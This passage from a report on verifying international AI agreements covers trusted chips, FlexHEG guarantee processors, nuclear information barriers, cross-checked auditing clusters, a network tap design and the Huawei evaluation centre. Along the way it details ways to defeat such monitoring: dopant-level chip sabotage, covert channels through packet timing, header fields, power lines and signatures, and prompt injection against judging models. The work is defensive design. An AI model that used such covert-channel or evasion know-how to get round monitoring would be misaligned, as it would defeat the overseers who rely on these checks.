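The calculation assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip. Its staff grind or etch a chip away layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. They can also measure the chip's behaviour in detail before they destroy it. If the chip turns out to be sound, they can use the measurements as a reference for testing the chips they leave intact.

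X-rays can show the inside of a chip without destroying it. Researchers at the University of Southern California and the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland helped produce three-dimensional images with a resolution of 4 nanometres, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024). However, imaging at this resolution needs a particle accelerator, and *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* describes the microscope methods as more realistic.

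Cankaya cites an attack that pictures of the layout can miss. Researchers sabotaged a circuit by changing its *dopants*, the impurities that give each region of silicon its electrical properties. They did this without adding circuits or altering the layout, so the change was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A laboratory that cannot see such a change in one chip will probably miss it in all 100, so dismantling more chips will not help.

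Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed possible attacks from design to manufacture and the defences against them. They conclude that no single technique gives enough protection and recommend combining several, with the most checks on the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage. Neutral verification bodies, and ways of sharing data without exposing trade secrets, would help overcome the industry's secrecy. A processor that examines a rival state's model weights would presumably be among the chips that need the most checks.

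### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Some researchers would put a trusted processor next to the AI chips in ordinary servers instead of in a separate room, an idea they call *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that security has to start in the hardware, because attackers have many easy ways to bypass software and purely cryptographic methods still require far too much computation for AI. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out the engineering for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

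Petrie and Aarne's *guarantee processor* is a small chip that monitors an *accelerator* (a GPU or another AI chip), checks its work against the agreed rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. The operator can show the certificate to the rival without revealing anything else about the work. They want the processor's design to be public, which is easier for a small chip that contains no trade secrets. Auditors would compare the design with scans of randomly selected chips.

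The makers could also use an *FPGA*, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. An FPGA has a regular structure, so physical changes may be easier to spot, and users can arrange the same logic in different ways to make sabotage harder. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing processors from several manufacturers and putting their outputs to a vote. This is similar to the designs that don't need a chip both sides trust.

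The second component, the *interlock*, sits on the path that all data and instructions must take to reach the accelerator. It lets the guarantee processor monitor what the accelerator receives and sends without relying on the accelerator's own reports. It can also encrypt outgoing data. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for it, because other companies can make replacement cards without redesigning the accelerator.

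They explain how interlocks could count the operations that go into a model when many accelerators share the work:

1. Each accelerator restarts with empty memory, and its interlock sets its count to zero.
2. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches a list of every accelerator that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
3. The receiving interlock adds any new names to its own list and keeps the higher count wherever a name appears on both lists.

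Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's list then contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. If the interlocks passed on only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and reach 5,000. A list covering a million accelerators would be about 30 megabytes.

An operator could cheat by bringing in the results of an earlier training run disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require either that an auditor vouch for outside data or that the data be held back for months, so that chaining runs together would be too slow to be useful.

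The third component is a *secure enclosure* around the hardware. If the rival only wants to check past work, the enclosure just needs to be impossible to open without leaving signs. If the operator has to guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure must also disable the accelerator, for example with a destructive voltage, before an intruder can get around the rules. In one design, a conducting mesh runs through the walls and the device derives its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so cutting the mesh destroys the key. These protections must work in an enclosure whose chips each give off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

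The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposed mechanisms that would withstand tampering even by states. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. This may be tolerable across a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, because the operator would have to break into thousands of enclosures unnoticed to gain much hidden computing. In the auditing environment, however, one successful break-in could be enough to falsify the answers.

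Petrie and Aarne wanted the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027 and outlined a programme costing $10 million to $100 million. If the parts fit existing hardware easily, they expected deployment within two to four years of April 2025, or between 2027 and 2029. If chipmakers have to build the parts into new accelerators, they estimated that those accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI work. When they wrote, the full system was still a design, although an existing prototype measured power use in detail.

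### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

People working on nuclear arms control have been trying for much longer to build electronics that two rivals can trust. Suppose a state agrees to dismantle some of its warheads. Inspectors need to know that a sealed container holds a real warhead and not a dummy, but measuring a real warhead's radiation reveals secrets about its design. An *information barrier* puts a computer between the radiation detector and the inspectors. The computer analyses the measurement and shows the inspectors only a pass or fail light.

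The host state fears that the box will store or transmit the measurement, while the inspectors fear that it will show a pass regardless of what is in the container.

American laboratories built several of these systems. Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) used a germanium detector, which separates gamma rays by energy finely enough to identify the radioactive materials in a warhead. To reassure the host, its designers gave the computer no memory that could hold the measurement after shutdown. They also kept the hardware and software simple so that both sides could inspect them.

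Sandia National Laboratories' Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) instead used a sodium iodide detector, which shows less detail, and compared each object with a stored *template*, the radiation pattern of a reference warhead. This avoids having to define what every warhead should look like, but the inspectors have to be sure that the reference warhead was genuine. The template is also secret, so the host has to keep it hidden from the inspectors while convincing them that nobody has replaced it.

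To make the processor easier to trust, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton University built an information barrier using the 6502, a 1975 processor found in home computers such as the Apple II. Its designers are very unlikely to have planned a back door for warhead inspections decades later. It also has only about 3,500 transistors, few enough to photograph the chip and work out its whole circuit. Each state can buy its own copies second-hand and compare them. A saboteur could still alter an old chip, but would have very little room to hide the change.

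These projects showed that the measurements work and that a very simple computer can handle them. American and Russian specialists demonstrated information barriers to each other, and Britain and Norway developed one together. But no treaty has used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead. Summarising three decades of work, Cankaya says researchers failed to build mutually trusted electronics for anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. The draft quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

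That record should make us cautious, but it does not settle the question for AI. No treaty in force has required inspectors to measure warheads this way, so states never had to decide whether an imperfect information barrier was better than none. Political disagreement may have held the technology back as much as doubts about the electronics did.

AI verification also needs far more computing. Replaying 3,200 requests takes 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which would take about 120,000 years even at a million operations a second, a rate higher than a 6502 can reach. Such a chip could still do other jobs in the auditing environment, such as comparing a few hashes or blocking any answer that isn't a pass or a fail.

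### A data centre that both states accept

The two states could also aim for a whole site that both trust. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which ordinary data centres would get narrow-purpose verification hardware, and a separate *mutually verified data centre* would run computations on confidential data without revealing it. They think states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

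This site could be small if it only had to check the rule about approved models, since a few dozen server CPUs could probably replay a day's sample, even while imitating a GPU's rounding. Checking training would require far more hardware. If the site had to replay 3 per cent of a training run on 200,000 GPUs, and keep pace with it, it would need about 6,000 GPUs.

Neither state would accept a site that the other had built alone. They could build it together, with each side watching the other lay the cables, or have a third country build it while both inspect the work. They could then buy ordinary servers through many dealers, without saying what they were for, and draw lots to decide which ones to install. A saboteur would have to alter a large share of the servers on sale to be confident of reaching the site. This would not protect the states from a manufacturer that puts a back door into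 every chip.

The site should have only one outgoing cable, with a filter simple enough for both states to inspect. Nobody should be inside while the site holds confidential data. If a machine breaks, technicians should enter only after the other machines have erased their memory, and they should leave the broken parts inside, because a faulty disk can still contain model weights.

These barriers protect the operator much better than they protect the rival. A back door that makes a processor approve a forbidden model only has to recognise a pattern that the operator has hidden in the data. It doesn't need to send anything out of the site, so the rival still has to trust the processors that do the replay.

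### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. The main reason is that nobody can prove a chip is free of sabotage. Inspectors can look for every known kind, but a well-funded state may have invented a new one.

Cankaya also has practical objections. Securing a chip's supply chain takes years and expensive facilities, even for one country's security agencies, whereas an AI agreement might need equipment within weeks or months. A trusted processor would also not be enough by itself. For example, a network tap that reads pulses of light needs a complex signal processor in its receiver, which the states would have to trust too.

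*If you can't trust then verify* also calls mutually trusted chips probably unworkable. It describes two sides that were willing to rely on their own domestic chips but feared that the other's spies would secretly add something to a shared design. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network tap to work without such a chip.

Supporters of mutually trusted chips can reply that the two states need good reason to think that sabotage would fail or be detected, not proof that there is none. No state can prove that the chips in its own military computers are free of sabotage, yet it uses them.

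To sabotage a small chip with a public design, an attacker would have to avoid detection by everyone who reads the design, the tools that check the layout and the laboratories that dismantle random samples. Even then, the chip would be inside a guarded building with a filtered output. The states could also use the other kinds of checks that Baker and colleagues propose, so they need not depend on the chip alone. The delay also matters less if they start years before they need the chip. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* claims that a verifiable supply chain is within reach, but acknowledges that protecting chips from people inside the supply chain needs more fundamental research.

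Layers of inspection help most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss one sabotaged chip in ten, and their failures are independent, only one sabotaged chip in 1,000 passes all three. But changing only the dopants leaves no trace in the design or the layout, so the first two checks can't detect it, and the microscope may miss it as well. Against this kind of sabotage, the three checks may be little better than none, and the states would need a test that measures electrical properties directly.

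The reply is also much more convincing for simple chips. An output filter needs very few circuits. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, so that it can recheck a sample of the accelerator's work. Blackwell has about 208 billion transistors, and 1/192 of that is roughly a billion. This is about 300,000 times as many as in the 6502. The processors that replay whole requests would be even larger.

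The two camps may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Cankaya's own design requires both states to accept some shared parts, but only simple optical ones that they can inspect. A mutually trusted output filter looks achievable with years of preparation. Whether both sides could trust a guarantee processor is an open question. On present evidence, Cankaya's objection looks right for the large processors that do the replay.

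A contest could provide better evidence. One team, knowing exactly how the inspectors work, would sabotage some copies of a small open chip, and the inspectors would try to tell them from sound copies. If the inspectors found all 60 of 60 sabotaged chips, the states could be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was no higher than 5 per cent, but only for the kinds of sabotage the first team tried. If the inspectors kept missing one kind, advocates of mutual trust would have to find a new test for it or give up on that type of chip.

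If no contestant managed to compromise the chip undetected, the result would be harder to interpret than if one had, because an intelligence agency that knows an undetectable method has a strong reason not to use it in a contest. It would be more persuasive if each state's security agency were willing to trust a jointly made chip with that state's secrets.

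## Cross-checking processors that only one side trusts

If two rival states cannot agree on a processor to trust, each can bring its own. Both processors receive the same confidential data and run the same agreed program, and no output is released unless their answers match. This prevents the rival from using its processor to leak the operator's secrets, because the operator's processor would not produce the same message. It also prevents the operator from passing off a forbidden model as an approved one, because the rival's processor would give a different answer. Cankaya recommends this approach over a chip that both sides trust, and expects that engineers could build most of it quickly from parts already on sale.

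The processors still need equipment to connect them, deliver the data and compare their answers. If either state controlled all of this equipment, it could bypass the comparison. The design therefore relies on a few shared optical parts that are simple enough for both states to inspect, and it lets each state watch what the other's equipment does.

### Connecting the two processors

Suppose the rival's processor only has to hash a file from the operator and send the hash to the rival. A *passive fibre splitter* divides the light in one optical fibre between two or more others, so that each carries the same signal. One splitter delivers the same file to both processors. Another, on the outgoing fibre from the rival's processor, lets the operator see every bit it sends. The simplest kind of splitter is made of fused strands of glass, with no electronics or software, and both states can examine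 it under a microscope. If a proper examination would destroy it, they can keep spares and send any splitter to a laboratory at short notice.

The rival also has to send its challenges in over a fibre, which could be used to leak secrets. Cankaya's design guards against this with an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction. In addition, only the outside device has a laser, and only the inside device has a light detector. The operator puts splitters on both sides of the isolator and watches for any light going the wrong way.

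The operator also hashes the file and compares the result with the output of the rival's processor. Only one hash is correct, so any other output from that processor means a fault or an attempted leak. But a splitter delivers copies of the output to the operator and the rival at almost the same time. If the rival's processor sent 256 bits of a secret key instead of the hash, the operator would notice only as the rival received them. To prevent the leak, the operator's equipment has to hold each message until the comparison is finished.

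That equipment can also remove signals that comparing bits would miss. The rival's laser could send the correct hash while encoding extra data in slight changes of wavelength, or by sending each message slightly early for a 1 and slightly late for a 0. The operator's equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and resends the bits with its own laser, which removes the original laser's variations. The operator can also remove the timing signal by sending the messages in batches or at random times.

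The last device to handle the rival's messages belongs to the operator, and it could replace the hash of a forbidden model's answer with the hash of something harmless. Cankaya solves this by adding another splitter after the operator's equipment. The splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the rival's processor, which can then compare that copy with what it sent.

If the processor finds a difference, it still has to tell the rival, and its alarm can only travel through the equipment that altered the message. Digital signatures help, because the operator cannot change a signed message without making the signature invalid. The operator can still delete messages, so Cankaya suggests that the taps also sign a running summary of their earlier hashes, which would reveal any gaps. However, a signature can carry hidden information if the signer can choose among several valid ones. The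 two states would need a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, which the operator could check without having the signing key. Cankaya still lists a secure alarm channel between processors that distrust each other as an open problem.

### The Secure Gateway Device

The network tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed for the edge of the data centre uses these parts in a fairly simple way. Its task never changes, the traffic fully determines the correct output, and the operator can check that output against its own copy of the traffic. The device hashes each packet's *payload* (the content, such as a customer's question) and cleans its *header* (the addresses and other details that computers need to deliver the packet).

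Headers need cleaning because some of their fields are arbitrary. For example, when a computer in the data centre opens a connection, it picks a port number from a range of about 28,000. That choice can carry almost 15 bits, and replaying the model later would not show whether it encoded a message. The device can fill some fields with zeros, but others have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection. Whoever supplies the random numbers for those fields could use them to send messages.

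Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol between two devices, one from each state:

1. Each device picks a secret random number and sends the other a hash of it.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits are the same and 1 where they differ.

If the operator's device picks 1011 and the rival's picks 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one device picked its number at random. Without the hashes, the second device could read the first number and then pick its own to produce any chosen result.

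Four bits would be too few in practice, because the other side could hash all 16 possibilities and see which one matched. Each device should therefore add a long random string to its number before hashing. A device could also refuse to reveal its number when the result was unfavorable, so the states should count refusals as faults. The devices prepare their numbers in bulk to avoid delaying the traffic, and use them in strict order so that neither side can save a convenient number for later.

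The operator can see the traffic before and after cleaning, and the hashes that leave. The rival's processors inside the device also receive the traffic, and check that the cleaned headers contain the agreed random numbers and that the operator's equipment has not altered the hashes. The rival's staff outside the data centre receive only the hashes and record when each one arrives.

The device also holds outgoing customer traffic briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule. If it releases packets every 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, each interval has room for up to 625,000 small packets. The operator could signal by varying how many it sent, which would carry about 19 bits per interval, or 1,900 bits a second. It could hide far more in the order of packets from different connections. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix both the order and the number of packets per connection,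 so the operator could send timing signals mainly by opening and closing connections. They estimate that the AI's own answers could carry 40 million bits a second if replay tolerates rounding differences, far more than the 1,900 from varying the number of packets.

Cross-checking doesn't help if the device's correct output reveals confidential data. Many AI services send their answers to customers one token at a time. If each packet contained one token in a predictable wrapper, and the device hashed each packet separately, the rival could hash the possible packets for all 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and read every answer by looking up the hashes. The operator's check would not detect this, because the hashes would be correct.

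Longer messages are harder to recover from their hashes by brute force. Cankaya and colleagues assume a specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, or about 5 × 10^20 in a month. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, the chip could try every plausible sequence of six tokens (10^18) in that month, but not every sequence of seven (10^21). They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together.

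Cankaya and colleagues had not tested the device in hardware as of their 2026 paper, but much of the hardware looks feasible to build. Other engineers have already built devices that clean headers at 100 gigabits a second. An FPGA that costs about $4,000 could hash roughly 410 gigabits a second using 13 per cent of its circuits. A first demonstration would need one AI server, one gateway device and one verification server, and a small team could probably build it in a few months. Specialists acting for each side would then try to defeat it, which would be a harder test.

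### Three clusters in the auditing environment

The auditing environment is much harder to build this way because its computers have to reassemble packets, replay large models and run whatever new checks the two states agree on. More complex software gives an attacker more flaws to exploit. But the environment handles only a small sample of records and has no customers waiting, so it can work slowly.

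Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters with different hardware and software and separate supply chains. The operator trusts one, the rival trusts another and a third party trusts the last. All are in the operator's data centre, each behind its own *air gap*, meaning that its only outside connection is through the monitored fibres. Together they might fill as few as three server racks.

The rival's challenge arrives over the one-way link. Splitters copy it and the operator's data to all three clusters, which makes it hard for the operator to give an honest-looking file to one cluster and a different file to another. Each cluster separately checks the data against the hashes, replays the model and applies the agreed rules. If the answers match, the operator's equipment sends the answer on, and both states see what it sent. If the answers differ, nothing leaves and the states investigate.

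Clusters with different hardware can agree only if honest computations give the same result on all of them. This is easy for comparing hashes but harder for replaying a model, because processors round differently. Cankaya's rounding program would let the clusters imitate the operator's GPUs without having the same type. It covers only NVIDIA GPUs, so an operator using another company's chips would need a new version. According to Cankaya, another project, Verde, got identical results on several GPU types by fixing the order of additions and using more precise numbers, but those GPUs were also all made by NVIDIA.

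Questions of meaning, such as whether a customer asked for help with a weapon, are even harder to cross-check. If each cluster used a different language model to answer them, the clusters would often disagree about innocent requests. If all three used the same model with the same settings, they would agree, but a prompt injection that worked on one would work on all of them. Cross-checking can show that each cluster ran the agreed model correctly, but not that the model's answer was right.

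### Using a fast processor that nobody trusts

Even a state's own cluster may need fast GPUs that the state cannot vet. Cankaya would therefore divide each cluster into two parts. A small trusted device called the *instructor* checks signatures, manages the data and compares results. A fast untrusted device called the *executor* does the heavy computation. The instructor's tasks are simple enough to run on an FPGA, and engineers may be able to prove mathematically that its logic is correct.

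The instructor withholds the expected answer from the executor, because a sabotaged executor could repeat it without doing the computation. Suppose the operator says that an approved model produced certain internal values from a certain input. The instructor gives the executor only the model and the input. The executor computes the values itself, and the instructor compares them with the operator's.

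The operator supplies the replay settings and any custom kernels, so it could still pass the expected answer to the executor by hiding it in them. The instructor should therefore accept only settings in a fixed format, and both states should sign all kernels in advance. Replaying tokens in parallel is faster, but it shows the executor the tokens it is supposed to choose. If the rival fears that another model wrote the text, the instructor has to withhold the text and make the executor generate it one token at a time.

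The method also needs answers that are hard to guess. If the question is whether a request broke the rules, a sabotaged executor could answer "no" every time and nearly always be right. The instructor could mix in known violations to catch this, but an executor might give false answers only when it detects a hidden pattern. A better defence would be to run the judging model on executors from different makers and compare its internal values as well as its verdicts.

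TrustGuard provides some evidence that a small device can supervise a complex one. According to Cankaya, the system places a *sentry* between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic on its own circuits, checks cryptographically that the data in memory is intact, and holds back each output until it has verified the steps that produced it. TrustGuard's developers tested the design in simulation and built a prototype sentry on an FPGA, with only 3,543 lines of code describing its logic.

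However, TrustGuard relies on one trusted sentry. Its developers did not test a setup in which two hostile states each bring their own sentry and must agree on what output to release. The sentry also checks the processor's work step by step, whereas Cankaya's instructor sees only the result. The prototype is therefore stronger evidence for holding back output until a small device has checked it than for withholding the answer.

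### When an answer may leave

Cankaya's draft requires all three clusters to agree before an answer is released. An alternative is to accept any answer that two of them agree on. A comparison of these rules should assume the worst case, in which each state has rigged the cluster it supplied.

| What a cheat wants | If all three must agree | If two of three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| A false pass for a forbidden model | The operator must also corrupt the third party's cluster and the rival's | The operator must also corrupt the third party's cluster |
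| A leak of secrets in the answer | The rival must also corrupt the third party's cluster and the operator's | The rival must also corrupt the third party's cluster |
| No answer at all | Any one cluster can block the answer | Two clusters must fail or give wrong answers |

If all three clusters must agree, each state can rely on its own. The rival knows that no false pass can get out while its own cluster works correctly, even if the operator has bribed the third party. The operator has the same assurance about leaks. The third cluster adds protection in case one state hacks the other's cluster.

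If agreement between two of the three clusters is enough, whichever state corrupts the third party's cluster can outvote the other, even if the other's cluster works correctly. An operator that did this could approve any forbidden model, while a rival could leak secrets through the agreed output format or falsely accuse the operator.

The two-of-three rule tolerates breakdowns much better. Suppose each cluster independently fails to answer one check in 1,000, and the environment does 1,000 checks a day. Requiring all three to agree would block about three answers a day, while requiring two would block about one every 11 months. The two-of-three rule would also stop the rival's cluster from sending a one-bit message by staying silent, since the other two would supply the answer anyway. This protection works only if the rival sees just the final answer, because an outvoted cluster could otherwise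 signal with its vote.

But a two-of-three rule also needs somebody to count the votes. When all three must agree, each state can enforce its own veto. The operator's equipment blocks any answer that differs from its own cluster's, and the rival ignores any answer without its own cluster's signature. Under a two-of-three rule, some device has to send answers that one of the states has rejected. The operator could use this device to suppress an accusation, and the rival could use it to send out secrets, so neither can be allowed to control it. The third party would probably have to run it, which would make both states even more dependent on that party.

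Requiring all three to agree also lets a guilty operator block a "fail" result. It would never let its own cluster confirm a violation, so the rival should expect silence instead. The rival therefore has to treat repeated silence as suspicious, though its own cluster or a broken cable could also be the cause. Agreed fault budgets limit how often either side can excuse silence this way.

The environment could keep a sealed record of all three clusters' answers and open it only to investigate a disagreement. If the third party's answer matched only one side's, suspicion would fall on the other side. A corrupt third party could mislead the investigators, but it could not release secrets or approve a forbidden model. For two rival states, it therefore seems best to require all three clusters to agree before anything leaves and to use the third party's answer to help explain disagreements.

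### One machine inside the other side's enclosure

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes two arrangements in which only one side's machine repeats the computation. As with the network tap, the verifier's device records commitments to all the traffic, here in encrypted form. The prover must later show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. This computation can run on the prover's machine inside an enclosure the verifier controls, or on the verifier's machine inside an enclosure the prover controls.

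If the operator's machine repeats the computation, the operator's weights stay on hardware the operator trusts. The rival must assume that the operator will use this machine to cheat, so the enclosure must keep the recorded answer from the machine until the machine's own answer is final. The rival must also know which model the machine is running. Otherwise, an operator that had used an unapproved model could hide the same model on the machine's disk and reproduce the recorded answer perfectly.

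The rival's equipment would therefore have to wipe the machine and then hash everything that entered it. Wiping may not be enough, as Cankaya lists storage that nobody can fully erase among the open problems for such checks. The rival's enclosure would also surround a machine that holds the operator's weights, and the enclosure's walls could contain aerials or power sensors. The operator would want to inspect the walls, add its own shielding and check every message that leaves.

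In the reverse arrangement, the rival can trust the computation because its own machine performs it. That machine holds the operator's weights, but the operator can surround it with as much shielding as it likes and control the outgoing fibre. The operator also has all the data, so it can repeat the computation and compare the answers before releasing the result. The rival's main fear is that the operator will open the enclosure and tamper with the machine, much as the owner of a commercial TEE could. To prevent this, the rival would want its own guards, cameras and seals around the machine.

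An operator with very valuable weights would probably prefer the first arrangement, because the weights would never be loaded onto a foreign chip. The second looks easier to make reliable. Guards and cameras can show whether anybody has opened a room, but a state would have to inspect a rival's chips nearly as thoroughly as if it meant to trust them to rule out hidden memory in the rival's machine. The three-cluster environment is close to the second arrangement but adds the operator's and third party's clusters as checks.

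### Flaws that the clusters share

Cross-checking works only if an attack that defeats one cluster fails against another. If each of the three clusters has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that all three contain one is one in a million. If they share software that has a 1 per cent chance of containing such a flaw, that chance rises to at least one in 100.

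The operator supplies the data, so it is well placed to exploit a flaw that the clusters share. It could send a badly formed packet through the tap, wait for a challenge, and use the packet to take over every cluster that ran the same program to reassemble traffic. Each state should therefore write its own version of that program from a common specification. Independent versions may treat unusual packets differently, though, and each difference can block an honest answer. The states therefore have to specify what counts as the right result more carefully as the clusters become more different.

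The N-Variant Systems project applied this idea to software. According to Cankaya, it runs several deliberately different versions of a program and withholds the output until they agree, so an attacker needs a single input that defeats every version. But it varies only the software, so it provides little evidence about whether processors from rival countries would fail independently.

Another design, SAFER PATH, guards against sabotaged hardware by using a small trusted device to spread a program across many untrusted processors. Cankaya notes that its security depends on those processors being physically different, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. Aircraft, railway and spacecraft engineers also compare the outputs of redundant computers before acting on them, though mostly to guard against accidental faults. These systems show that comparing results before release is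 practical, but not whether processors supplied by rival states would resist the same attack.

Separate supply chains may be hard to find for the fastest chips, since few factories can make them. Instructors could use older and simpler chips, which more countries can produce. The states would then rely mainly on having instructors from separate supply chains, and the executors could come from the same factory as long as the instructors withheld the expected answers.

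### Machines that have seen the secrets

While it runs, the rival's cluster holds the operator's weights and customer data in readable form, so it needs much better shielding than the ordinary servers, where Cankaya aims only to keep hidden communication below about 1,000 bits a second. But the auditing environment is small, so the operator can use much thicker shielding and guard it more closely than it could the whole data centre.

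After a check ends, the rival's cluster may still hold a copy of the weights somewhere the operator can't find, so the operator cannot let the cluster leave. The rival would like to take it back occasionally to look for signs of tampering, but its staff would have to examine it in the operator's building, under observation, and may miss tampering that a full laboratory would find. When the two sides no longer needed the cluster, they would have to destroy it there.

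The rival also has secrets to protect. The operator's cluster must run the same checks as the rival's, including any hidden tests, so that their answers can be compared. The operator could read those tests if it could remove a disk from its own cluster afterwards. The rival therefore needs a say over who may enter the room and what they take out, even though its secrets are worth much less than the weights.

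### Installing and powering the clusters

A single hidden fibre added while the clusters are brought in and connected could defeat the whole arrangement, so both states should have people present from delivery until they seal the room. The operator will want to search the rival's cluster for transmitters, while the rival will worry that a thorough search gives the operator a chance to alter it. To settle this, the rival could deliver ten identical clusters, and the two sides could draw lots to pick one to install unopened. The operator could then take the other nine apart. If the rival had hidden a transmitter in only one cluster, it would have a one-in-ten chance of getting it installed. Cankaya's draft leaves the details of secure installation open.

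The power supply is also an open question. A processor uses more power when it works harder, so the rival's cluster could vary its workload to send a signal along the power cable to someone outside. Cankaya ranks power lines and radio among the fastest side channels and recommends fitting filters to the power lines. Strong filters exist, but manufacturers assemble and test them mostly by hand, which is a serious obstacle to protecting every data centre but much less of one to protecting a single room.

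The operator could also misuse the power supply. It could cut the power to stop an unwelcome answer, or briefly lower the voltage to try to make the rival's cluster miscalculate. Batteries inside the room would help against both attacks if the two sides disconnected the mains during each check. If the environment has three racks that each draw 10 kilowatts, an eight-hour run would take 240 kilowatt-hours, about as much as four electric car batteries hold. Both states would have to inspect the batteries, since modern ones contain electronics.

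### In the operator's building or a shared one

Cankaya prefers to place an auditing environment in every monitored data centre, at least for protecting the operator's secrets. The confidential data then never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. It also means guarding more rooms. If a state had 20 data centres, and each environment had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking during a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18 per cent.

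A shared environment would give the states only one room to secure, so they could put much more effort into guarding it. If they kept the chance of a leak at 1 per cent, leaks would be much rarer, but a single one could expose the secrets of all 20 data centres. The operators would also have to send their data there safely. An adversary could copy the encrypted files in transit and wait for somebody to steal the keys.

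The rival may still prefer a shared building, because the operator would find it harder to enter secretly and tamper with the clusters. But tampering with the rival's cluster would let the operator pass a check it should fail only if it also corrupted the third party's cluster, and later inspections may reveal the tampering. By contrast, the operator cannot undo a theft of its weights. A room in the operator's building that neither state can enter alone is therefore probably the better choice for the 200,000-GPU data centre.

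## Inspecting source code and hardware configuration

Every intermediary described so far depends on equipment that needs to be inspected. Before the two states seal the auditing environment, the rival needs to know that the operator's cluster runs the agreed program, and the operator needs to know that the rival's cluster contains no hidden transmitter. Inspectors would first review the source code, then check the installed program and the wiring, and finally take some devices apart in a laboratory.

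Britain has tried much of this on Chinese telecommunications equipment. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the British government about the risks of using the company's products in the country's networks. Huawei acted as the prover and the government as the verifier.

### How the Huawei centre worked

Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, but its staff were UK personnel with security clearance, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013). The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) acknowledges that a parliamentary committee doubted the centre could be independent of Huawei's headquarters. The government then set up an Oversight Board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with a senior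 Huawei executive as deputy.

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff. New recruits worked under escort until they passed the same vetting as British intelligence officers, which typically took six months. The staff read Huawei's source code, tested its hardware, and built copies of British operators' networks to see how the products behaved together. The NCSC wanted them to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years, and they completed 39 evaluations in 2018. Huawei also needed the building to be secure, and its own teams approved it for storing all of the company's source code.

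### Reading the source code

Much of the code in the auditing environment would be new, and both states could read it freely. But the replay also requires the software and custom kernels that ran the operator's models, which the operator has to supply and which may be trade secrets. The rival's experts would read them in a controlled room, on computers with no outside connection, and leave their notes behind.

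Inspectors compare the code with the signed plan, which serves as the specification. For example, they can find every line that sends data to the outgoing fibre and trace which data could reach it. If the code passes, they have found no way for it to break the plan, but they may have missed one, and the machine may be running different code.

HCSEC's experience suggests that inspectors are at serious risk of overlooking something in large programs. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre's analysts could not have examined Huawei's products effectively without tools that scan all the code. In 2018, they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including default passwords and basic memory errors. Some serious flaws they had reported earlier remained in newer versions.

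The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. This would only partly reassure a treaty inspector, because a state that wanted a back door could disguise it as an ordinary mistake.

Two teams that inspect a system separately can compare their results to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, with 20 flaws on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so its 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be 60. Together the teams have found 50, leaving about ten still to be found. However, the estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. A deliberately hidden flaw will probably escape both teams, and the estimate will be too low.

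### Matching the source code to the installed program

Before a processor can run a program, a compiler translates the source code into a *binary*, a file of machine instructions that people can hardly read. An operator could therefore show the inspectors one version of the source code and install a binary built from another. Unless the inspectors can confirm that the installed binary was built from the code they reviewed, they learn little from their review about the program that is running.

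The usual way to check that a binary came from the inspected source code is a reproducible build, in which the inspectors compile the code themselves and compare hashes. This works only if the same source code always produces the same binary, and with ordinary software it often doesn't. A compiler may write the time or a folder name into the binary, or combine parts of the program in a different order each time. To prevent this, the two states would have to use the same compiler, settings and outside components for every build, and start each one on a clean machine.

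HCSEC first tried to match source code to binaries in 2011. The attempt failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei delivered the code again in 2017, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* notes that every new package contained more than before.

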